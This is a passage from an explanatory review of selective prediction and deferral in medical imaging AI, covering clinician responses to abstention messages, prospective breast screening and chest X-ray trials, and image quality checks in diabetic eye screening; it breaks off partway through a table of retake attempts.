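Accuracy suffered much less than AUROC. Averaged over all referral rates, accuracy was 90%, compared with 86% without referral. The two measures can diverge when most of the remaining cases belong to one group. Suppose the program keeps 290 diseased eyes and ten healthy ones and calls them all diseased with equal confidence. It is right 97% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and it gets every healthy eye wrong. Selective risk can be low despite such errors, so a hospital should also check errors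 separately for sick and healthy patients.

More elaborate estimates of uncertainty did not fix the problem, but two other methods did. Split referral ranks the "healthy" and "diseased" predictions separately by confidence and refers the same share of each. It needs no retraining and works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, as long as higher confidence means a better chance of being right. The other method retrains the program with unlabelled images from the new site, so that the program relies less on features that only distinguish the two sites. Retraining gave the best results on retinal photographs, while the two methods did about equally well on chest X-rays.

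At an American screening centre, CoDoC improved on both the breast-cancer program and the radiologists while cutting readings by 55%. The program had never trained on patients from that centre, but CoDoC had relearned its deferral range from 8,783 local cases with known outcomes, including 139 cancers. Because CoDoC learns from outcomes, it can also defer confident scores in a range where the program is often wrong. A new hospital would first need to collect outcomes for its own cases, which can take years in cancer screening.

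### Rare conditions in intensive care

Selective prediction can also worsen performance without a change of hospital. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested programs that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The main program, MedFuse, combines chest X-rays with health records. Its average AUROC was 0.739 when it answered every case. When it left out uncertain cases, its average AUROC across different thresholds was 0.705.

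Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the problem to severe miscalibration among patients who have the condition, especially when the condition is rare. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2 percentage points overall, but 49 among patients with the condition and 9 among those without it.

This split does not prove that the probabilities were wrong. Suppose 7% of patients have a condition and a program gives everyone a 7% chance of having it. That program is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are off by 93 percentage points for patients with the condition and 7 for the rest. MedFuse's errors for one group of respiratory diseases were almost the same, at 92 and 6 points. The large errors may therefore mostly show that MedFuse has trouble recognising rare conditions.

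The way the programs measure uncertainty may also contribute to the drop. Uncertainty is highest when the predicted probability is near 50%. For a rare condition, almost all the probabilities are well below that, so the patients with the most uncertain predictions are also those with the highest predicted risk. Referring them first is sensible because a doctor then examines the patients most likely to have the condition. But the program is left with patients at low predicted risk, including sick patients it failed to identify, and its AUROC on them can easily fall.

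The study scores only the cases that the program decides itself, so it doesn't show whether patients would be worse off once doctors had assessed the deferred cases. It does show that a confident "no" can be unreliable for a rare disease.

Giving rare conditions more weight in training helped on average. Selective prediction, which leaves out uncertain cases, now raised AUROC from 0.742 to 0.764. Lechuga López and colleagues still consider the weighting inadequate because the gains varied greatly between conditions and were rarely statistically significant for individual ones.

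### Gaps between patient groups

A rule that improves average accuracy can widen the accuracy gap between groups of patients. Suppose a program makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients in group A and 100 errors on 1,000 in group B. It then declines to answer for 100 patients from each group, which removes 40 of the errors in group A but only 20 in group B, where it assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers. The overall error rate among patients it answers for falls from 7.5% to 5%. Group A's rate falls from 5% to 1.1% and group B's from 10% to 8.9%, so the gap grows from 5 points to almost 8.

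The intensive-care study found this kind of uneven benefit between patients with different conditions. It did not compare patients by sex or ethnicity, so it is only indirect evidence about those groups.

Deferral can also narrow the gap between a program and radiologists in groups where the program does worse. In the English mammograms, the breast-cancer program wrongly recalled more healthy women over 70 than the radiologist did. CoDoC deferred more often for these women, although it was not given their ages. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC still did no better than the radiologist for them. In the German study, the program alone detected fewer cancers than radiologists in several groups defined by features such as breast density and tumour size. With referral, sensitivity did not fall significantly in any group.

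"No significant fall" can mean only that a group was too small to reveal one. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) gives the example of a skin-image system that made no serious errors on 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. If the true error rate were 5%, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no errors in 42 cases (0.95 to the power of 42). Ruling out a 5% rate with the usual 95% confidence would take 59 cases without an error, and more here because the researchers had tried several rules. Even a large hospital may not have that many cases of a rare disease in a small ethnic group.

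### Stored opinions and real clinicians

All the deferral results above assume that clinicians would decide the deferred cases just as they did without AI, and old records cannot test this assumption. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that CoDoC's results assume independent readings, and that many clinicians instead use AI as an aid. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also says that retrospective studies are limited in showing how AI affects practice. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, tried to account for these effects in a study of past mammograms.

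A radiologist who knows that a program has deferred a mammogram might look at it more carefully, or might take the deferral as a hint that something is wrong and recall more healthy women. The mix of cases would also change, because the program would clear many of the easy normal mammograms. The stored opinions come from radiologists who read every mammogram, and reading only the difficult ones could make them more alert or more tired.

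A small change in how many cancers radiologists miss could matter in either direction. Referral raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points at the two German test sites, so the gain would disappear if radiologists using the program missed three more of every 100 cancers than they did without it.

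## Experiments on how clinicians respond to abstention

Few experiments have tested how people make decisions when they know that a program has declined a case. In the main experiment with clinicians, hiding an AI's wrong predictions prevented some of the harm those predictions would have caused, but patients still missed out on treatment more often than when clinicians worked without AI. Most other evidence on abstention comes from members of the public doing tasks outside medicine.

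### Automation bias

The usual argument for hiding an unreliable prediction is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

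*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that AI errors swayed very experienced readers less than inexperienced ones. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%, though each group gave only 30 ratings of these scans. Training in AI may protect doctors less than experience does. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour AI course, but those offered ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered correct advice.

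Clinicians don't always trust an AI more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from an AI rather than a person. The radiologists also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

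### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether hiding an AI's wrong predictions would restore clinicians' own judgement. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly hospital doctors, to diagnose and treat acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, and they can occur together. Each has its own treatment, so a clinician has to make three decisions for every patient.

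Each clinician worked through nine online cases, drawn from 45 real patients. Each case included a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians completed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. The other group saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any unreliable score.

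The researchers chose the unreliable scores by comparing the AI's predictions with the true diagnoses, which at least four doctors had determined from each patient's records. They picked 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about 10% of the 28 were right. Three of each clinician's six AI cases included at least one of the 28. The table covers only decisions about these 28 predictions.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
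|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition left untreated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring instead of showing wrong predictions almost restored diagnostic accuracy and eliminated nearly all of the unnecessary treatment that wrong predictions had added. But missed treatments were as common after a deferral as after a wrong prediction. Without AI, clinicians treated 69% of patients who had a condition and 40% of those who did not, a gap of 29 percentage points. Wrong predictions reduced the gap to 4 points, and deferral raised it only to 17.

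Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42% after deferral, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but that increase was not statistically significant. The researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, so the treatment result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

Without AI, clinicians missed fewer treatments than diagnoses, presumably because they sometimes treated a condition as a precaution even when they thought the patient probably didn't have it. This makes sense if leaving pneumonia untreated is worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. After a deferral, the difference shrank from 8 points to 4, so clinicians may have treated less often as a precaution.

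Deferral still gave the best results across all the predictions. On the 107 that were mostly right, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% in the deferral group. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives roughly 73% correct without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but the patients who are worse off are the ones whose conditions the AI left to the clinician.

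Two gaps in the study's design make it hard to tell what caused the rise in missed treatments. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the rise. The study also had no group in which the researchers hid the AI's wrong predictions without telling the clinicians. Such a group would have separated the effect of the deferral message from the effect of seeing only some of the AI's scores.

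### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this. Before seeing the AI cases, clinicians in the deferral group had to select a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But they could not continue until they selected it, so choosing it does not prove that they remembered or believed it.

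If clinicians read a deferral as "no disease", they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than without AI. The rate was almost unchanged, at 41% with deferral and 40% without AI. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from 19% to 68%.

Clinicians who had used a decision support tool before missed treatments only slightly more often after a deferral than without AI (37% versus 35%). Among first-time users, the rate rose from 30% to 43%. This is consistent with newcomers misunderstanding the message. However, the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

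Another possible explanation is that the scores still on display drew attention away from the conditions whose scores were hidden. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the AI gives heart failure a high score but defers on pneumonia. Heart failure explains the breathlessness, so the clinician may treat it and stop looking. This would cause missed treatments without reducing unnecessary ones, which matches the results better. An experiment could test this by hiding all three scores for some patients and checking whether the extra missed treatments disappear.

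Deferral also made cases seem harder. On a four-point scale, the average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with deferral. The increase is small, and it isn't obvious why finding cases harder would lead clinicians to treat less often, since it could equally make them more careful.

The study also differs from clinical practice. The clinicians knew that no patient depended on their answers, and a real program cannot use the true diagnosis to decide when to defer. More importantly for unsupported inputs, the AI withheld predictions because they were wrong, not because the X-ray was bad. The clinicians had enough information to make a diagnosis, but a blurred X-ray may not provide enough.

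### Changing what the notice reveals

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, included the comparison that the respiratory study lacked. They asked 198 members of the public to judge whether photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which could be distant or camouflaged. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its hidden predictions were right for exactly half.

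Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. The last two accuracies in the table can be calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| Message with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI deferred, with its prediction | About 59% |
| The AI's prediction only | About 57% |

Participants did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder, although they did not record how long participants took. The notice may also have helped by contrast. The AI had deferred on every photograph, but participants did not know this, so photographs without a notice may have seemed easy. This contrast would disappear in a clinic where doctors see only deferred cases.

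Showing the AI's prediction alone raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs, so wrong predictions were often shown to someone who was already unsure. Participants also followed the AI more when they were less confident. Automation bias may therefore be strongest on the cases that a program defers, which is a good reason not to include its best guess in the deferral notice.

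The two experiments do not directly contradict each other. Each photograph required only one decision, so participants did not have to divide their attention among several predictions. The main results also combine missed animals with false alarms, so they would not reveal a shift from one to the other. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

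### Effects beyond a single case

A deferral rule also determines which cases a clinician sees together. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a pneumothorax. When the methods were set to defer 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If the condition was equally common in the test data, it would appear in roughly 12% to 15% of the deferred X-rays.

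Pesenti and colleagues tested whether an uneven mix of image types affects people's judgement by having 226 members of the public classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were. Their accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth also fell when those were the common type. The researchers suspect that after giving the same answer many times in a row, people start to doubt it and switch.

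For radiologists who receive mostly healthy deferred cases, this would mean more false alarms. Earlier research on rare targets, including cancers in mammograms, found instead that people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. It is therefore hard to predict how a new mix of cases would affect radiologists' errors.

Abstention can also affect how people treat the AI's later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 455 people making financial decisions. One group learned that the AI would give advice only when the advice was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The other group always got advice.

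Both groups then received advice on two more decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53.3% of those recommendations in the abstention group and 38.2% in the other. Everyone else accepted slightly fewer after abstention (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), a difference that could be due to chance.

Confident users are the most likely to ignore good advice, so this result is encouraging for a program meant for specialists. But on the two decisions where the AI abstained for one group, it recommended a different option to the other group, even when their first choice was already good. Some of the gain may come from sparing confident people unnecessary advice. The AI's advice was also always sound. If a program were less reliable, greater acceptance of its advice could do harm.

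### What a deferral message could include

As of late 2026, no radiology study seems to have varied the message a system shows when it declines to answer. The closest study is *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), which varied the messages of a program that flags possible cancers. Across four experiments, 152 non-experts searched mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The program was right about two thirds of the time. Participants missed fewer cancers when it showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest than when it used less definite wording or put a message on every image.

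Displaying "Cancer Absent" therefore seems riskier than marking nothing, but people also rely too much on the absence of marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also found that participants missed many cancers when the program marked nothing. A program that normally marks nothing when it finds nothing therefore needs to display a message when it abstains. The table shows what that message could include.

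| Part of the message | For the blurred wrist X-ray | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the program declined | "No AI result" | Raised accuracy on wildlife photographs; missed treatments still rose in the respiratory study |
| The withheld prediction | Leave it out | Lowered accuracy on wildlife photographs |
| Reason | "The end of the radius is blurred" | Untested in these experiments |
| Scope | "This applies to fractures, not to the metal plate" | The respiratory study deferred on each condition separately but compared no alternative |
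| Warning against a false negative | "A fracture has not been ruled out" | The respiratory study taught a similar point beforehand but did not test its effect |
| Next step | "Repeat the X-ray" | Untested in these experiments |
| General policy on when the program declines | Explained in training | Tested only together with abstention, in financial decisions |
| Mix of deferred cases | Explained in training | Proposed by Pesenti and colleagues, but untested |

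The reason for abstaining is probably the most important addition to the message, because the right next step depends on it. "The model defers to you" doesn't distinguish a sharp but ambiguous image from a blurred one, and it could encourage a doctor to make a confident diagnosis from an image that cannot support one.

The warning is also worth testing, since missed treatments were the main harm in the respiratory study. A doctor who reads "a fracture has not been ruled out" after every deferral might order unnecessary CT scans or learn to skip the sentence. More explanation may also have little effect. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulated study of lung nodules on CT scans, neither the type of tutorial nor the type of AI output significantly changed radiologists' assessments.

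A better experiment would give radiologists both sharp and blurred X-rays and randomly vary the program's message. Some would see only that the program had declined to answer, while others would also see the reason, the warning or the next step. Counting missed fractures, unnecessary scans and requests for retakes would show which parts of the message help.

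## Prospective studies of radiology workflows

Prospective studies run a program on patients as they arrive, so they can record what radiologists do with its results rather than rely on opinions in old records. PRAIM in Germany, AITIC in Spain and MASAI in Sweden were large studies of AI in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A British study of chest X-rays was a silent trial, in which the program ran in the background and its results did not affect anyone's care. All these programs sort images by how likely they are to show disease, but the studies divided the reading differently.

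| Study | Images the AI rates as low risk | All other images |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists read them, with a "normal" tag in the AI software | Two radiologists read them; the AI software shows an alert if its user clears a highly suspicious one |
| AITIC, AI strategy | Nobody reads them | Two radiologists read them with AI support |
| MASAI, AI group | One radiologist reads them with AI support | Two radiologists read them with AI support |
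| British silent trial | Radiologists report them as usual | Radiologists report them as usual |

### Normal tags and delayed alerts

PRAIM put into practice the referral method that Leibig and colleagues had tested on past mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. When the program, Vara, classifies a mammogram as normal with high confidence, it adds a tag that radiologists can see in their list of cases before they open the images. When it classifies a mammogram as suspicious with high confidence, it shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the mammogram to be normal. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The program gives no result for the remaining mammograms,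 which radiologists read as they would without AI.

Delaying the alert should limit automation bias, because radiologists form their own opinion first. The researchers acknowledge that the "normal" tag, by contrast, may exploit automation bias to reduce unnecessary recalls.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the program tagged 59.4% of mammograms as normal and triggered an alert for 1.5%, which left about 39% without a result. Radiologists had already flagged many of the suspicious mammograms, so the alert appeared on only 2,233 of the 3,959 that triggered it. They changed their decision on 1,077 of those 2,233, and 204 of these women had cancer. The researchers say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have flagged some of the cancers without the alert.

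After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always progress, so some women may have received a diagnosis and treatment they did not need.

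Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those without a result and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The study measured these times only in the AI group, so it can't show whether the normal tag sped up reading, since clearly normal mammograms are quick to read anyway.

Radiologists still read the tagged mammograms, so they could catch some of the program's mistakes. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. The program also rated 107,164 mammograms in the control group as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among those, or about one in 4,300. The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with the tag making radiologists less thorough. However, the numbers are small, and radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with normal-rated mammograms in the AI group (1.2%, compared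 with 1.1%). Neither count includes cancers that both radiologists missed, which only longer follow-up can reveal.

#### Choosing when to use the AI

The comparison between the groups is also less reliable than its size suggests, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. A mammogram counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported it with the AI software, and each reader could choose the software after seeing the tag. Some read all the tagged mammograms with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which moved likely cancers into the control group. The usual program could, for example, zoom in on all four views at once, and it made case conferences easier when colleagues used it too.

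The researchers corrected for it by giving the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the AI's rating and the radiologists who read them. Before the correction, the recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group than in the control group (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000). After the correction, it was 2.5% lower. The correction may well be right, since some radiologists recall more women than others with or without AI, but the recall result depends on it.

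UC San Diego's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* describes a US trial that avoids this problem by randomly switching the AI on or off for each mammogram. The trial aims to include 400,000 mammograms.

The PRAIM researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall would have been 15.0% lower.

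### Leaving mammograms unread

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a similar arrangement, called AITIC, with 31,301 women in Córdoba. The trial applied two strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI strategy, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Those that scored 7 or lower counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

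Radiologists also read every woman's images in the standard strategy, so no woman depended on the program alone, and the researchers could count cancers among the images that the AI strategy left unread. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, reports that the AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread. The number of readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768.

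The trial tested detection and recall for noninferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 5% of the standard rate. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2%, so it was noninferior and also significantly higher than with the standard strategy. Recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, an increase of 14.8%, which exceeded the margin. The confidence interval for that increase runs from 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above 5%, so a larger trial would probably have failed on recall too.

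The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, about the same yield as the standard strategy, in which 13% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. A screening programme might reasonably accept the extra recalls in order to find the extra cancers, although the trial's own criterion for recall did not allow for this.

In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with its program to 54 missed without it. The 11 include only cancers in examinations that radiologists did not read. Radiologists using the AI strategy also missed 13 others that the standard strategy found, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

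Nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in tomosynthesis images, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. That is about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with about one per 5,400 unread ordinary mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to be sure the rates differ, but the gap is a reason to check the cut-off separately for each type of image. ScreenPoint Medical notes that neither the program's US clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a human reader.

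### One reader or two

Every woman in AITIC received both strategies, so the study could not show whether the AI strategy would leave more cancers to be found later. MASAI could compare later cancers between strategies because it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

The MASAI trial also used Transpara but gave the program less authority. Its registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), assigns one radiologist to examinations that score 1 to 9 and two to those that score 10, which the researchers expected to be about 10% of the total. The radiologists see the score and marks on suspicious areas. They recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding is an obvious false alarm. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram, so the AI mainly determines whether a second one does.

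Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. They recalled 2.1% of women in the AI group and 1.9% in the control group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group had 44.2% fewer readings.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit was just below the trial's non-inferiority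 margin of 1.20. This makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely but does not show that AI reduced them.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity would rise even if some of the extra cancers detected would never have caused symptoms. The interval-cancer rate does not have this weakness, so it is the most informative result from the three breast-screening studies.

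### Automatic reports on normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to clear automatically than mammograms because they can show many different diseases, and hospital patients often have at least one. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial program on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Only 429 of the X-rays were normal. The program correctly cleared 120 of them, or 28% of the normal X-rays and 7.8% of the total. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, one of which had a critical finding. The hospitals' own reports had missed 28% of the abnormal X-rays and 6.5% of the critical ones.

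A later Danish study tried different thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 patients. According to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, the program could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays while detecting at least 98% of the others. It missed critical findings less often than the radiologists' reports did, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's condition when they interpret an image and the program does not.

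#### The British silent trial

According to another RSNA summary, Plesner's group had suggested a larger prospective study in which radiologists would still review every X-ray that the AI reported. The British silent trial came close to this. Storey, Chung and colleagues (*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, 2026) ran a commercial program on 63,083 adult chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The program classified 12,422 (20%) as normal and the rest as abnormal.

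Experts reviewed the cases where the program and the radiologist's report disagreed. After excluding 412 cases in which language-processing software had mislabelled the report, they identified 31 clinically significant findings that the AI had missed, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 X-rays. If a hospital stopped reading the X-rays that the program classified as normal, the selective risk, which is the miss rate among those X-rays alone, would be more useful. It is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25%, so about one in 400 automatic normal reports would have missed something significant. The true rate may be higher, because a tumour that both the program and the radiologist overlooked would not have caused a disagreement for the experts to review.

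The program would also leave radiologists with many normal X-rays to read, because its specificity was 35% and it classified about 22,000 normal X-rays as abnormal. Storey and colleagues conclude only that hospitals could give nearly a fifth of chest X-rays lower priority for reporting. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that UK regulations currently require a human to sign off each report, so British hospitals cannot let AI report X-rays on its own. They propose that if the law changes, radiologists should keep checking a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reports as normal.

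#### When a normal X-ray is not enough

An X-ray can be sharp, complete and correctly classified as normal and still not answer the doctor's question. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A program that receives only the image can report no abnormality, but it can't tell that this patient needs another test.

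The British randomised trial LungIMPACT shows how long diagnosis can take when a cancer is not detected on an X-ray. The trial used AI to move abnormal X-rays up the reading queue, which did not significantly speed up diagnosis. NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary from a London research centre, reports that 558 patients were diagnosed with lung cancer during the trial. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when neither detected the cancer. Some of those undetected cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray, since X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers.

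#### What the share of cleared X-rays means

Few other studies have tested automatic sorting prospectively. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective. The share of X-rays that the programs sorted without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%.

A program can have a high share and still perform poorly. The 99.8% came from a study of just over a million X-rays in India, in which the program missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033). About 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were still normal, because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal.

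### Examinations the software could not process

A program may also fail to return any result, but the main figures from these studies have no separate category for such cases. In AITIC, the 19,917 unread examinations and the 11,384 that radiologists read with AI support add up to the full total of 31,301. The categories in PRAIM and the British silent trial also add up to their full totals. Any failed examination must therefore have been excluded before the count or included in one of the program's categories. PRAIM reports that the program produced predictions for all women, and it reports no processing failures.

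The exclusions that the trials do report mostly have other causes. PRAIM left out 666 women whose outcomes were missing and 610 whose examinations were cancelled. MASAI excluded 19 women, but its abstracts give no reason. LungIMPACT excluded 4,405 of 97,731 X-rays, which *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* attributes to problems with data compliance or randomisation. AITIC excluded women with breast implants in advance, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. Implants can hide part of the breast tissue, so this removed one group whose images might not have supported an answer.

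Smaller studies of past examinations give a rough idea of how often software fails:

- In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs rejected 34 CT scans in a study of about 5,000, or 0.7%. The researchers could not investigate why, partly because they would have needed proprietary information from the manufacturers.
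- *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports no missing or indeterminate results among 522 chest X-rays.
- *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* excluded 67 of 851 emergency patients in Madrid, or 8%. This figure combines X-rays for which the AI gave no result with X-rays that senior radiologists judged to be of poor quality.

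The 0.7% for CT scans is close to the 0.9% of examinations that BoneView rejected in Berlin. The higher figure from Madrid suggests that poor images may be more common than outright software failures, although it does not separate the two.

An unusable image that the software processes could be more dangerous, because nobody receives a warning. If a mammogram is too blurred to show a small tumour, the software may give it a low score. In PRAIM, two radiologists would still read the image, perhaps quickly because of the "normal" tag. In MASAI, one radiologist would read it, and in AITIC's AI strategy, nobody would.

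Like the tests on past cases, these trials mostly involve usable images, so their overall results are weak evidence about unusable ones. If 0.5% of AITIC's examinations had been unusable, about 157 women would have been affected, and probably only one of them would have had a cancer that screening could detect. The program could have cleared all of those images without noticeably changing the trial's detection rate.

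## Field studies of image quality checks and retakes

The breast and chest X-ray trials reported little about images their programs could not read. Diabetic eye screening offers better evidence because its software often checks each photograph immediately. A nurse or assistant photographs the retinas, and the AI looks for blood vessel damage from diabetes. If a photograph fails the quality check, the software requests a retake. If the retakes also fail, the patient usually goes to an eye specialist.

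### Six attempts in the first autonomous trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, which became the first AI that the FDA authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. The trial took place in ten American primary care practices, and the maker, IDx, funded it. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. They followed these steps:

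1. Take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the centre of vision.
2. Submit them to the quality software, which checks focus, colour, exposure and the area of retina in view. If they fail, it reports whether the fault lies in the framing or in the image quality.
3. Retake failed photographs, up to three attempts in total.
4. If the third attempt fails, widen the pupils with eye drops, which can take half an hour, and make up to three more attempts.
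5. If all six attempts fail, record the result as "insufficient quality".

Specialist readers graded separate, higher-quality photographs of 852 participants. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of them (96%) and none for the other 33. Abràmoff and colleagues report how many retries the 819 needed, so we can estimate how often each attempt succeeded.

| Attempt | Patients photographed | Patients whose photographs passed |
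|---|---|---|
| First, without drops | 852 | 530 (62%) |
| Second, without drops | 322 | 70 (22%) |
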